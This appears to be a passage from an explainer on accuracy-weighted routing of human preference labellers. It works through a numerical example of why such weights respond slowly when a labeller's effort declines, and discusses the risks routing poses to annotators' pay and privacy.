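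The method responds slowly to a decline because each labeller's weight depends on their whole record. With five labellers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. Suppose one labeller has an average squared error of 0.1 for 50 rounds and then 0.25, which is the error from always reporting a 50% preference. After round 100, their weight is still 2.5 times that of someone who reported 50% from the start. To track changes in effort, the method would have to discount older results.

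Routing can also harm annotators. Someone whose accuracy drops in the afternoon could lose paid hours, perhaps because they missed a few gold questions by chance. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use accuracy records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only to route work. They also point out that a system that stops sending someone work can't detect when their accuracy recovers. It has to keep sending them a few items, and an annotator who knows this has less reason to fear taking a break.
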